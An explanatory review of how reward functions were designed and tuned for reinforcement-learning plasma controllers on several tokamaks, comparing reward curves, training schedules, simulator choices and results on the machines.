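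Tracey and colleagues remark that, in theory, many choices of reference values should be roughly equivalent, because each curve only rescales the same error in the same direction. They attribute the differences in practice to imperfect optimisation. That is a fair account if a policy can get the error to zero, but if it can't, two curves may rank policies differently. For example, one policy might always be 1 cm off, while another is exactly right half the time and 2 cm off the other half. The default reward gives the steady policy 0.84 and the uneven one 0.77, but the strict reward gives them 0.47 and 0.59, which reverses the ranking. The 1999 theorem on potential-based shaping doesn't cover changes of this kind, and a designer who tightens a reference value to help learning may also be changing the goal.

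### Strict from the start, or strict at the end

The snowflake task is harder because the policy has to discover how to make a second X-point and bring it to the right place. The team applied the same default and strict values to the X-point component and compared four ways of training. In the two-stage version, they trained a policy with the default reward and then continued with the strict one. To check whether longer training alone could explain any gain, they also continued training the default policies without changing the reward.

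| Training in the snowflake task | X-point error (cm) | Shape error (cm) | Current error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.669 ± 0.491 | 1.122 ± 1.460 | 0.848 ± 1.710 |
| Default, trained for longer | 0.541 ± 0.112 | 0.723 ± 0.159 | 0.502 ± 0.423 |
| Strict from the start | 1.199 ± 1.102 | 4.536 ± 3.268 | 6.143 ± 4.602 |
| Default, then strict | 0.289 ± 0.027 | 0.845 ± 0.097 | 0.717 ± 0.624 |

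Two-stage training cut the X-point error by 57% compared with the default. Policies that simply trained for longer achieved about a third of this gain, so the rest came from the stricter reward. The two-stage policies were slightly worse on shape and current than the longer-trained ones. Tracey and colleagues note that these differences are not statistically significant but read them as a possible trade-off, which the designer would have to settle by choosing one policy over another.

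Using the strict reward from the start, which had worked well in the holding task, mostly failed here. The resulting policies typically could not bring the second X-point to its target. A policy that puts an X-point 5 cm from its target scores 0.006 on that component, and with a strongly negative $\alpha$ this one component dominates the reward, so progress on the shape, which might have led the policy towards the snowflake, hardly changes the score. The two settings are therefore harmful in combination, which someone tuning the reference values alone could easily miss. The wide intervals suggest that the outcome varied a great deal between runs, and Tracey and colleagues say that a strict reward makes success less likely but not impossible.

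Two-stage training worked and the schedule in the holding task did not, although both change the reward during training. The reason may be that a single switch gives the critic a fixed reward to learn before and after it, while the schedule kept changing the reward for more than half of the training. The experiments can't settle this, because the team tried the schedule only on the holding task and the two-stage method only on the snowflake. Tracey and colleagues add that an algorithm from optimal control could replace RL in the second stage and refine the rough strategy that RL found in the first.

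They end this discussion by writing that "reward function design is an art" and that some better structure may exist. In Tracey's talk from the same year, a table comparing classical control with RL puts "Reward function engineering" opposite the tuning of control parameters. It also contrasts the usually clear relation between a classical controller's parameters and its performance with a "black-box agent". The snowflake results illustrate this difference. An engineer who raises an integral gain knows roughly what will happen to the loop, but the team needed several sets of training runs to find that halving the bad value and setting the good value to zero gave the best result on one task and the worst on another.

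### Integral action, put back by hand

To reduce the lasting bias in the plasma current, the team computed the average error outside the network and appended it to the policy's observations:

$$e^{IF}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the difference between the measured and the target plasma current at step $i$. They used the average instead of the sum to keep the input within a convenient numerical range, and they mention a decaying average, which gives recent errors more weight, as an alternative.

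Unlike a true integral, the average does not guarantee that a steady error is removed, because the average of a constant error settles at that error and the loop can come to rest there. It also reacts slowly late in a discharge. If the current has been exactly on target for 0.9 s and then runs 1 kA off for 0.1 s, the average moves by only 0.1 kA. Tracey and colleagues tested the input in simulation on the holding task, comparing three training runs that used it with three that did not, and found that it considerably reduced the bias in the current. The shape errors were slightly higher but comparable. Part of the benefit may come from giving the policy an explicit error signal, which the 2022 design did not include.

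A later experiment used a true integral of the error. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a policy to control only the plasma's vertical position. The reward at each step was simply the reduction in distance from the target, and an episode ended if the plasma strayed 5 cm. They then describe supplying the accumulated error from outside the policy, as an additional observation, a light correction to the commanded voltage, or both.

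They compared the versions in simulation, on a reconstructed discharge other than the one used for training. Their main index multiplies the size of each error by the time at which it occurs, so errors that persist late in the run count heavily. A lower score is better. The PID controller in the comparison uses the machine's design, with an added filter and a much weaker integral term.

| Controller | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Coil voltage (V, root mean square) |
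|---|---|---|
| PID | 6.67 | 35.7 |
| Linear-quadratic regulator | 96.07 | 37.7 |
| Linear-quadratic regulator with integral | 9.20 | 36.8 |
| RL policy | 14.14 | 24.4 |
| RL policy with integral | 3.06 | 30.3 |

Without the integral, the RL policy tracked less accurately than the PID controller. With it, the policy was the most accurate of the five controllers, but it used more voltage and took 19 ms to settle instead of 10 ms. The linear-quadratic regulator needed the integral far more, since it never settled within 5 mm of the target without one. Xing and colleagues later ran an RL policy on EXL-50U itself for more than ten discharges, but their comparison with and without the integral comes from simulation.

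### Cutting the discharge into pieces

The remaining experiments concern training time. On the showcase task, Tracey and colleagues saw the total reward climb smoothly to about 80 out of 100 and stay there, sometimes for days, before jumping to nearly 100. During the plateau, the policy could already stretch, move and hold the plasma, but had not learned to divert it through an X-point.

Long episodes make this discovery slow, because a policy has to try the right action at the scheduled moment, and every attempt begins with hours of simulating the discharge up to that moment. The 2022 work had already shown that extra simulators don't help much beyond a certain number.

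The team cut the discharge into two or three shorter episodes, called chunks, and divided the 1,000 simulators into groups. One group still ran the full discharge, while each of the others repeated a single chunk. The later chunks let the policy practise making an X-point from the first hour of training. With three chunks, the policy reached a reward of 96 in about 10 hours, compared with 40 hours for the usual method (averages over three runs). Dividing the simulators equally gave about the same result as assigning more of them to the full discharge.

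Each chunk needs a starting state, which the team computed with FBT, an older code that finds the coil currents for a given plasma shape. FBT ignores the currents induced in the vessel wall and the changing currents in the ohmic coils, so the state at the end of one chunk may not match the state at the start of the next. Tracey and colleagues worried that the policy would exploit this mismatch, for example by driving the coils hard towards their limits because the currents would reset at the next chunk. They saw no such behaviour, which they attribute to the simulators that played the full discharge without resets. They recommend that 25% to 50% of the simulators do this.

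Chunking saves some computing time but requires more design decisions. A person chooses where to cut, what state each piece starts from and how many simulators work on it. Someone who already knows that the X-point is the hard part can choose better cuts.

The team also tested in simulation whether a policy trained on the showcase task could follow altered targets without further training. This was possible in principle because the policy receives its targets as inputs.

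| Change to the target | Reward (out of 100) | Error in the altered quantity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 0.5 kA; 0.67 cm |
| Current 10 kA higher | 94.7 | 2.8 kA |
| Current 20 kA higher | 89.9 | 5.7 kA |
| Current 50 kA lower | 76.7 | 6.3 kA |
| Plasma 2 cm lower | 97.3 | 0.78 cm |
| Plasma 10 cm lower | 84.7 | 3.4 cm |
| Plasma 20 cm lower | 33.5 | 4.9 cm |

The policy met the 2022 team's standard of 5 kA and 2 cm for the two smallest changes of target and missed it for the other four. Continuing to train the old policy on the new target was faster than training from scratch for every change of current. For changes of position, it helped at 2 cm and in two runs out of three at 10 cm, but was worse than training from scratch at 20 cm. A change of target therefore often requires another training run, even when the reward formula stays the same.

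### What carried over to the machine

Tracey and colleagues were wary of a simulator that their policies had been trained to exploit, and tested several of the improvements on TCV. In the holding and snowflake tests, the policy took control at 0.45 s.

For the holding task, they compared a policy that predated the new work, one trained with the new software and simulator settings but without the stricter reward, and one trained with the stricter reward as well.

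| Policy | Shape error in simulation (cm) | Shape error on TCV (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 0.688 | 1.209 |
| Updated training, default reward | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Updated training, strict reward | 0.178 | 0.863 |

In simulation, the policy trained with the strict reward had half the error of the updated policy, but on the machine it did worse. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance in that discharge was near the edge of the range they had simulated, and that the strictly trained policy was less able to tolerate it. The error was small at first and grew during the discharge, which fits their explanation but also fits others. Each policy was tested in only one discharge, so the ranking might not hold in a repeat. The difference of 0.165 cm is also small next to the uncertainty of about 1 cm in locating the plasma's edge, though some of that uncertainty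 probably affects both discharges alike.

The larger gain on TCV, from 1.209 to 0.698 cm, came with the updated training and no change to the reward. Tracey and colleagues conclude that further improvement in simulation would help little in this case, and that work should focus on the difference between the simulator and the machine.

For the snowflake, Tracey and colleagues ran a policy whose reward they had shaped for X-point accuracy. It formed two X-points 34 cm apart and brought them to within 6.7 cm of each other. The error in the X-points' positions was 1.74 cm, down from 3.66 cm in the comparable 2022 discharge. They report a 59.7% reduction, but the reduction calculated from the errors they list is about 52%. The shape was slightly less accurate than in 2022.

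It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the reward, because the team ran no snowflake discharge with the updated training and the default reward. The simulations suggest that the reward may account for the smaller part, if their figures are comparable. In simulation, the 2022 policy had an X-point error of 3.46 cm, while policies with the updated training and the default reward averaged 0.669 cm. The strict second stage lowered that to 0.289 cm.

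The snowflake discharge also ended badly. The policy struggled to keep a consistent shape, the plasma's vertical oscillations grew, and the X-point that set the plasma's edge kept switching between the two in the pair. The plasma disrupted 0.58 s after the handover. Tracey and colleagues measured the tracking error only while the policy was in control, so the 1.74 cm figure does not include the disruption.

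The test of chunking on TCV went better. A showcase policy trained with three chunks ran its discharge as expected, with no noticeable sign of the joins between chunks. Tracey and colleagues take this to show that the faster training does not reduce quality, but a single discharge is limited evidence for that.

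## The reward recipe reused on DIII-D and EAST, 2025 and 2026

Tracey and colleagues called reward design an art. If they are right, each new machine might need its own long round of trial and error. Next Step Fusion, a company in Luxembourg, has come closest to testing this. Its engineers applied the TCV recipe to DIII-D in 2025, adapted it to a harder task there in 2026, and in October 2026 published a controller for a simulated EAST, China's superconducting tokamak. Teams on EXL-50U, the real EAST and WEST in France have written their own rewards.

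### Three components on DIII-D

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025; journal version in *Nuclear Fusion*, January 2026) trained policies to hold one plasma shape steady on DIII-D. Like the TCV policies, each one works directly from magnetic probes, flux loops and coil currents. It commands the 18 shaping coils.

The reward has three components, which measure how far the plasma's edge (on average), its X-point and its magnetic centre, the point around which the field surfaces nest, are from their targets. Each distance is scored with the logistic curve used on TCV, with a good value of 0 and a bad value of 8 cm, and a smooth minimum with $\alpha = -5$ combines the three scores. An error of 4 cm, half the bad value, scores $2/(1+\sqrt{19}) \approx 0.37$. The TCV defaults of 2022 would have given it 0.18, but DIII-D's plasma has nearly twice the radius, so the two settings are about equally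 strict relative to plasma size. An episode ends if the plasma strays more than 16 cm from its target, a distance that scores 0.006.

This reward is shorter than the TCV rewards because the policy controlled only shape and vertical position, so DIII-D's existing system presumably still controlled the plasma current. The reward also has no terms for coil currents or power supplies, and those constraints are in the simulator instead.

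The team used a discount factor of 0.9 instead of TCV's 0.99. The simulated DIII-D policy acts every 1 ms and the TCV policy every 0.1 ms, so both have a planning horizon of 10 ms (the time step divided by one minus the discount factor). With 0.99, the DIII-D policy's horizon would have been 100 ms.

### Power supplies, wiring and sensors

Subbotin and colleagues trained each policy in under 24 hours on a cluster with 512 CPU threads, running 50 copies of their simulator, NSFsim. Training took about 500,000 interactions on average, or a little over eight minutes of plasma time. They describe the method as largely independent of the machine, requiring only "a pre-configured tokamak simulator with an actuator layer model". Much of the expert work went into the simulator and the actuator model.

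On DIII-D, devices called choppers set the coil voltages. Their response to a command is nonlinear and depends on the coil current and the supply voltage. The team added a chopper model from GSevolve, an existing DIII-D simulator, so that the policy could learn to command the choppers directly. The team also had to model the electrical bus that many of the coils share, because charge can build up on it and limit how hard the supplies can drive the coils.

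Operators connect coils to power supplies through a patch panel, and they may rearrange the connections when they want a different plasma shape. The team restricted each policy to one arrangement. They built four policies and tested them on three patch panels.

| Policy | Plasma used as reference | Probes | Flux loops | Starting states in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL24 no. 1 | High confinement | 56 | 38 | 119, from 5 discharges |
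| RL24 no. 2 | Low confinement | 56 | 38 | 1,898, from 9 discharges |
| RL25 no. 1 | High confinement | 48 | 30 | 2,230, from 14 discharges |
| RL25 no. 2 | High confinement | 46 | 23 | 2,230, from 14 discharges |

Someone had to choose the sensors before training each policy, because the policy needs the same inputs on the machine as in training. Broken sensors probably account for part of the reduction between the two generations. In later DIII-D work by the same company, 33 of 114 magnetic sensors were out of use.

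The two generations also differ in how the team simulated plasma pressure, which pushes the plasma outwards. For the 2024 policies, the team drew random starting temperatures (between 1,000 and 5,000 electronvolts at the plasma's centre) and let the simulated plasma cool without external heating. This saved computing time, but the policies trained mostly on plasmas with falling pressure. For the 2025 policies, the team started from measured temperature and density profiles, scaled them by a random factor of up to 4, and held them constant throughout each episode.

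On the machine, the 2024 policies kept errors in shape and centre below 2 cm only at low pressure, and the errors grew as operators added heating. In one discharge with more heating than the reference plasma, the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall. The 2025 policies kept the shape within 1.5 cm and the centre within 1 cm, and changes in heating had no visible effect on the centre or the X-point. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new treatment of pressure. That is plausible, but the 2025 policies also had different reference plasmas and more starting states. The published reward is the same for both generations, so the improvement seems to have come from the simulator and its data.

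Control of the X-point remained weak. Over 11 discharges, the 2025 policies typically placed it within 0.4 cm horizontally but about 4 cm off vertically. The reward is unlikely to have caused this error by giving the X-point too little weight. With errors of 1.2 cm in shape, 0.6 cm in the centre and 4 cm in the X-point, the three scores are 0.78, 0.89 and 0.37, and their weighted average, the combined reward, is 0.45. The X-point has 83% of the weight in that average, so the policy already had most to gain from improving it. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the error to the current near the plasma's edge, which affects the X-point's position and which they did not control during training.

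### Several hundred preliminary runs

The 2025 policies each hold a single shape. In the follow-up, *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to move between shapes and cope with missing sensors. They kept the logistic curve, the 8 cm and the $\alpha$ of −5, but dropped the component for the magnetic centre. They also changed the termination rule so that an episode ends if the average shape error grows by more than 8 cm from its starting value. Each episode can begin far from its target, so a fixed limit would probably have ended many of them immediately.

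Choosing the targets took more work than adapting the reward. Eleven numbers describe a shape, and random combinations are often physically impossible, so the team selected shapes from more than 329,000 reconstructed plasmas in DIII-D's records. They added a shape to the training set whenever it differed from the last one added by more than 8 cm on average, which left 120 shapes. During training, the target switched to a random one of these every 0.25 s. The team also lengthened the planning horizon to about 33 ms.

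To handle missing sensors, the team switched off a random 30% of the magnetic sensors in each episode, a figure they also set by hand. In simulations with the set of sensors that were actually broken on DIII-D, policies trained with 10%, 30% and 50% of sensors missing had average shape errors of 5.4, 4.1 and 3.9 cm. The 50% policy sometimes lost the X-point altogether, so the team chose 30%, which happens to be close to the real failure rate of 29%.

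Sorokin and colleagues also compared their policy with isoflux, DIII-D's standard controller, which shapes the plasma by equalising the magnetic flux at a set of points. They ran both controllers in GSevolve, a simulator they had not used for the reward or the training, and also ran the policy on DIII-D itself.

| Target | Policy, simulated (cm) | Isoflux, simulated (cm) | Policy on DIII-D (cm) |
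|---|---|---|---|
| Hold, centre at 1.685 m | 4.50 | 1.87 | 3.41 |
| X-point at 1.36 m | 3.42 | 2.73 | 2.58 |
| X-point moved to 1.31 m | 3.73 | 2.65 | 3.16 |

The figures are average shape errors. Isoflux was more accurate in all three cases, which Sorokin and colleagues attribute to engineers having tuned it for this operating point. They see tolerance of missing sensors as the policy's main advantage.

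On DIII-D, the policy's X-point error in the first case was 6.91 cm, compared with 2.76 cm in the GSevolve simulator. The team suggests that DIII-D's raw magnetic signals may contain a constant offset, which EFIT, the standard reconstruction code, has been calibrated to correct for. If so, a policy that skips reconstruction also loses the benefit of years of calibration, and someone has to supply that knowledge another way.

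The experiments published by Sorokin and colleagues consist of eight training runs of about 24 hours each on one graphics processor, but the whole project involved "several hundred preliminary training runs". If these were as long as the final runs, they would have taken several hundred days on the same processor, though many may have been shorter. Sorokin and colleagues do not say how many of them were used to develop the reward. Still, the number suggests that the published reward was not a first attempt, even though the team was reusing its own recipe on a machine it had already controlled.

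### A simulated ramp-up and eleven components

Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, set a task with a longer sequence of events. Each episode starts with a small, round plasma that touches EAST's inner wall and carries about 41 kA. Over the next 1.2 s, the policy has to raise the current and density, enlarge the plasma, detach it from the wall by forming an X-point above and below it, and hold that shape. The episodes run in NSFsim. The team wants a discharge-planning tool that lets physicists propose targets without retuning a controller each time.

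The reward has eleven components, if the two X-points count as one:

- Seven score tracking: plasma current, density, the plasma's centre, its boundary, the magnetic flux at the target boundary points, the X-points, and the balance of flux between the two X-points.
- Three score operating limits: the spread of currents among the coils of the central solenoid (which drives the plasma current), the current in the coil inside the vessel, and how close any coil is to its maximum.
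- One applies only while the plasma leans on the wall and rewards contact at mid-height.

A smooth minimum with the same −5 merges them, but the logistic curve has gone. In its place is a Lorentzian,

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + (d/m)^2},$$

where $d$ is the error and $m$ is a margin that the designer sets for each component, the error that earns one half. The margins are wide: 50 kA for the plasma current, 30 cm for the X-points and 60 cm for the boundary. The table compares the resulting scores with those from the DIII-D curve.

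| Error | DIII-D curve | EAST, X-points | EAST, boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 cm | 0.37 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 8 cm | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 16 cm | 0.006 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

An 8 cm error in the X-point's position loses the policy almost all of its reward on DIII-D but almost none on the simulated EAST. This probably helps explain why the EAST policy's X-point errors settled at around 8 cm. Adishchev and colleagues expect longer training and "more aggressive margins" to improve accuracy, and acknowledge that a conventional controller can do better.

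With such lenient scores, the termination rules do much of the work of keeping the plasma near its targets. There are four kinds:

- Survival: the simulator must find a valid equilibrium, the current must stay above 20 kA, the minor radius (the distance from the plasma's centre to its edge) above 0.2 m, and the edge safety factor above 2.
- Tracking: no boundary point may be more than 20 cm from its target, and the current must stay within 50 kA of its own.
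- After the plasma has left the wall: it must not touch the wall again, its X-points must stay within 20 cm of their targets, and the flux difference between them must stay small.
- Engineering: the spread of currents in the central solenoid may not grow by more than 9.5 kA.

The engineering rule is there to make the policy use the solenoid only for driving the plasma current, as an operator would. Without it, the policy could use some of the solenoid's coils to shape the plasma. No rule covers the safety factor at the plasma's centre, which settled at 0.5 to 0.6 in all three example discharges. In real tokamaks, values below 1 usually lead to repeated collapses of the hot core.

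The team also kept a classical controller that handles the vertical instability through the coil inside the vessel, so the policy never has to learn the fastest part of the problem. The policy chooses the gas supply and the changes in current for nine groups of coils. Its discount factor of 0.99 gives it a horizon of 100 ms, ten times as long as in the 2025 DIII-D work. Its 109 inputs include boundary and X-point positions, which a reconstruction code would have to supply on a real machine.

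### The bonus for leaving the wall

The hard part of the task is the transition from the wall to a diverted plasma, which can happen only after a few hundred steps of successful control. Adishchev and colleagues note that a policy that never attempts it is "rewarded comfortably" for holding a stable plasma against the wall. They therefore add 1 to the reward at every step once the policy has produced ten observations of a diverted plasma with a current above 100 kA, without breaking the rules for the diverted phase. The combined score of the other components never exceeds 1, so a policy earns more per step for a poor diverted plasma than for a perfect one against the wall.

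Suppose, as an invented example of the bonus's effect, that a plasma against the wall scores 0.9 at every step and a newly diverted one only 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding the plasma against the wall indefinitely is worth $0.9/0.01 = 90$ and diverting it is worth at most 50, so the best policy keeps it on the wall. With the bonus, each diverted step earns 1.5 and diverting is worth up to 150. A diverted plasma that collapses after 92 ms then scores higher than one held against the wall indefinitely, ignoring any extra penalty for the collapse. The bonus therefore gives the policy a stronger incentive to attempt the transition than to make the diverted plasma last.

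The policy learned the transition, but it altered the rest of the ramp-up to do so. In all three example discharges, the X-points formed at about 0.2 s and about 100 kA, just when the bonus becomes available, regardless of the intended final current. The elongation had already reached 1.8 by then. Its target, which rises steadily from a round plasma to just under 2 at 0.6 s, was only about 1.3 at that point.

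By a rough estimate, this puts the top of the plasma 12 cm from its target, which is within the 20 cm limit and lowers the boundary score only to about 0.96. The designers meant to allow short deviations in shape and position around the transition, so this is not quite a reward loophole. But Adishchev and colleagues report that the plasma elongated much faster than the targets required, and that this happened in almost all versions of the policy, across different training settings and random seeds. They argue that the policy is making the transition smoother and the plasma more stable, which may need a special shape. The early bonus and the lenient boundary score could also produce this behaviour, and a training run without the bonus threshold at 100 kA would help distinguish the explanations.

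The team then tested one policy on 1,024 scenarios spread evenly over the range of targets.

| Target current | Diverted at some point | Diverted for at least 0.5 s | Diverted until the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 100% | 85% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 98% | 84% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 59% | 33% | 28% |
| All | 86% | 67% | 58% |

Adishchev and colleagues count a scenario as successful if the plasma reaches the diverted state at all, which gives the 86% success rate. They conclude that the policy can reliably reach everything below 300 kA, although about one in four of those scenarios did not stay diverted until the end. Most failures to divert occurred when a high current had to fit into a small plasma, which the team believes is infeasible for physical or engineering reasons without external heating. The test cannot distinguish infeasible targets from feasible ones that this policy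 failed to reach, so a planner who uses the policy to map what the machine can do could wrongly rule out feasible targets.

### Shorter rewards on EXL-50U

On EXL-50U, Guo and colleagues trained a policy to control the plasma's current and position, but not its shape. Their reward is the plain average of three scores. The current score uses the TCV curve, with a bad value of 15%. The two position scores use a steeper curve that stays high for small errors and then drops quickly, reaching 0.05 at an error of 5 cm vertically or 15% radially. They chose these curves because the current changes slowly and may be far off early in training, whereas a displaced plasma soon threatens stability.

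The printed formula may differ slightly from the one used. The position scores reach only 0.95 at zero error, so the total reward for a 100-step episode can be at most 96.7, yet the reported training reward settles at 98.6.

A plain average sufficed here, perhaps because the task is easy, but the reward left some of the policy's behavior unconstrained. The policy drove the shaping coils to nearly zero current. It also shifted work from one pair of position coils to another, which Guo and colleagues say may reduce the margin of vertical stability in high-performance plasmas. They recommend adding stability to the reward. A conventional PID loop still handled fast vertical control because the policy runs too slowly for it. Trained on plasmas that touch the wall, the policy could not fully sustain diverted ones.

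Guo and colleagues make the most explicit claim about effort. Training took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card, which they call orders of magnitude faster than the days to weeks of manual adjustment that PID tuning typically takes. But this compares one training run with a whole design process, leaving out the work of building and checking the plasma model, fitting the power supplies, calibrating the position estimate, and choosing the curves and their scales. They also report deploying the policy without further tuning on site, but in the acknowledgements they thank one chief scientist for designing the experiment's control scheme and another for "crucial algorithm optimization suggestions" during the experiment.

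On the machine, the policy's average radial error between 500 and 800 ms was 5 mm, against 16 mm for a PID-controlled discharge with similar targets. The average error in current was about the same, but the current fluctuated more under the policy. The paper's text reports a 41% reduction in mean squared radial error, while the values in its table imply 83%. The table fits the reported averages and spreads better.

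Xing and colleagues used an even shorter, one-term reward for vertical position on the same machine. The reward at each step is the reduction in distance from the target. Without discounting, these reductions add up to the starting distance minus the final one, whatever happens in between. The path matters only because discounting makes later rewards count for less and because an episode ends at 5 cm. The reward is close to the potential-based shaping of 1999, but it is not added to any other reward. It works as a goal because discounting turns it into a small penalty on the error at every step.

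Because the reward was so simple, the expert knowledge had to go into the simulator and the training settings. Xing and colleagues rebuilt the simulated plasma from measurements of a past discharge at 10 ms intervals. To check the simulator, they ran the machine's own PID law in it. For one discharge, the simulated plasma swung widely or escaped control until they scaled the position signal by a factor of 2.3 and added noise fitted to that discharge. Another discharge needed a factor of 2.6. They also set the voltage limits, the measurement delay and the episode length.

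On the machine, the policy kept the average error at 1 to 5 mm in most of the seven analysed discharges, about the same as PID, and used less coil voltage than PID in all seven. The comparison used neighbouring 100 ms windows of the same discharge. In one discharge, the policy's accuracy visibly worsened when the plasma current began to ramp down, which it had not been trained for.

### The real EAST, HL-3 and WEST

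*Reinforcement Learning Based Plasma Shape Control via Isoflux scheme on superconductor tokamak* starts from the classical isoflux scheme and applies it to the real EAST. The researchers train a policy to stabilise the boundary by reducing the differences in flux between the boundary and the X-point. They propose a new reward to suit isoflux control and the machine's voltage limits. They also give the policy a history of past signals, because currents in EAST's double-walled vessel delay and complicate its response. Both changes come from knowledge of EAST, and neither was part of the TCV recipe.

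Researchers on HL-3, another Chinese tokamak, have instead tried to avoid training for each new target. *Plasma Shape Control via Zero-shot Generative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers ten discharges at plasma currents of 300, 500 and 600 kA, including plasmas that touch the wall and diverted ones. The error in current had a standard deviation of 4.5 kA. The EXL-50U policy lacked this breadth, though breadth is little indication of how much work went into designing the HL-3 controller.

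*Magnetic control of WEST plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* describes a policy for controlling plasma shape, position and current, trained on NICE, a French code that computes the plasma's equilibrium. A poster about the project by Kerboua-Benlarbi, Nouailletas and colleagues, *Deep reinforcement learning for magnetic control on WEST*, summarises the reward as following the planned trajectory and maintaining the initial current. Episodes end when the currents or the safety factor cross set thresholds, or when the simulated time runs out.

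The poster contrasts the "specific tuning of control parameters" in classical control with the "single reward function" of RL, but it also lists "robust reward engineering" and training on gradually harder tasks, apparently as work still to do. Kerboua-Benlarbi and colleagues thank Felici and DeepMind's fusion team for their advice and expertise in using RL for magnetic control. WEST's designers therefore had help from people who had already made the mistakes on TCV, which a team with only the published formulas would lack.

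## Avoiding plasma instabilities on DIII-D with a short reward and a trained predictor

Most of the rewards so far describe where the plasma should be and how much current it should carry. A plasma can meet those targets and still become unstable inside. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), Seo, Kim and colleagues trained a policy for DIII-D that raises the plasma's pressure while trying to prevent one such instability. Their reward is a two-line formula with one adjustable number. In IFLScience's *AI Just Cleared A Big Hurdle On The Road To Nuclear Fusion*, their co-author Azarakhsh Jalalvand explains that the team tells the model the goal and what to avoid, without teaching it all the physics. That describes the reward fairly, but the reward relies on a neural network that the group had trained on more than a decade of DIII-D discharges.

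### Tearing modes and normalised pressure

The safety factor, $q$, describes how field lines wind round the ring, and it changes from the plasma's centre to its edge. Where $q$ is a ratio of small whole numbers, such as 2, field lines close on themselves after a few turns. In a tearing mode, the plasma's electrical resistance allows the lines there to break and rejoin, forming closed loops called magnetic islands. The tearing mode at $q = 2$ is the most likely to end in a disruption.

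High pressure makes tearing modes more likely. In a hot plasma, the pressure gradient drives part of the current. An island flattens the gradient and removes some of that current, which makes the island grow. Islands normally rotate with the plasma, but they can lock to the wall. In one DIII-D discharge, the mode appeared at 3.25 s, locked at 3.40 s and disrupted the plasma at 3.80 s.

Physicists measure pressure by $\beta$, the plasma's pressure as a percentage of the magnetic field's. To compare plasmas of different size, field and current, they use the normalised pressure

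$$\beta_N = \beta\,\frac{a B}{I_p},$$

where $a$ is the plasma's minor radius in metres, $B$ the magnetic field in teslas and $I_p$ the plasma current in megaamperes. Fusion output improves with $\beta_N$, so an operator wants it as high as the plasma will tolerate.

### A reward with two cases

The reward is

$$R(\beta_N, T; k) = \begin{cases} \beta_N & \text{if } T < k \\ k - T & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

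where $T$, the "tearability", is a predicted likelihood of a tearing mode between 0 and 1, and $k$ is a threshold that the designers set to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.7. Both $\beta_N$ and $T$ are predictions for 25 ms after the policy acts. For a plasma with $\beta_N = 2$, the formula gives these rewards:

| Tearability | $k = 0.2$ | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
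| 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

When the tearability is below the threshold $k$, only higher pressure increases the reward, and when it is above, only lower tearability does. Any action that brings the tearability under $k$ scores higher than every action that does not, so the policy does best by getting under the threshold and then raising the pressure as far as possible. The reward includes nothing for a safety margin, so a plasma just under the threshold scores as well as one far below it at the same pressure.

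The training procedure helps explain why such a short reward was enough. At each iteration the algorithm draws a plasma at random from past experiments, the policy chooses its commands, and the predictor returns $\beta_N$ and tearability 25 ms later. The predictor does not return the plasma's new state, so each training example, as described, is a single decision. The designers would therefore not have needed termination rules, a reward schedule or a carefully chosen discount factor. The balance between the reward's two cases also matters little, because multiplying the penalty by ten would leave the best action unchanged, though it might affect how easily the algorithm finds it.

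Seo and colleagues credit RL with choosing better long-term actions than a greedy controller would. However, the training they describe has a horizon of only 25 ms, and searching the possible commands with the same predictor could in principle find the same actions, though more slowly than the trained policy does.

### The predictor

Seo, Conlin and colleagues had built the predictor a year earlier, in *Multimodal Prediction of Tearing Instabilities in a Tokamak*, from 639,555 time slices of 8,505 DIII-D discharges between 2011 and 2022. The network is small, with 12,086 parameters, and takes 16 inputs. Five are profiles (curves that give a quantity from the plasma's centre to its edge), and eleven are single numbers for the magnetic field, plasma current, shape and heating. The profiles are measured at the present moment, while the single numbers are the values proposed for 25 ms later.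 This lets the network estimate how the plasma would respond to a command, which the tearability model that Fu and colleagues used on DIII-D in 2020 could not do.

The group made many choices by hand. They used the strength of magnetic fluctuations to label slices as unstable, removed unphysical profiles, and chose the 25 ms step to match the time a DIII-D plasma takes to lose its heat. Unstable slices were rare, so they repeated them in training until they were as common as stable ones. They also gave the tearability term in the training error a weight of one third, which they found empirically.

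Repeating the unstable slices raised the AUC for predicting tearing from 0.887 to 0.907. The AUC is the chance that the network ranks a random unstable slice above a random stable one. The $R^2$ of the pressure prediction fell slightly, from 0.971 to 0.957.

The AUC of 0.907 may be too high. Seo and colleagues divided "data samples" between training, validation and testing in the ratio 7:2:1. If those samples are individual time slices, near-identical slices from one discharge, which contributes about 75 on average, could appear in both the training and test sets. For a later DIII-D predictor, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, kept all slices from a discharge in the same set to avoid inflating the result, and reached an AUC of 0.85. Their data and labels were also different, so the difference in AUC can't be attributed to the split alone.

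Repeating slices to balance the training data also changes what the threshold $k$ means. If 5% of the original slices were unstable (an invented figure), a well-trained network trained on equal numbers of stable and unstable slices would output 0.5 for plasmas that tear about 5% of the time, 0.2 for about 1% and 0.7 for about 11%. The designers therefore could not treat $k$ as an acceptable probability of tearing, and had to find out on the machine what each value did.

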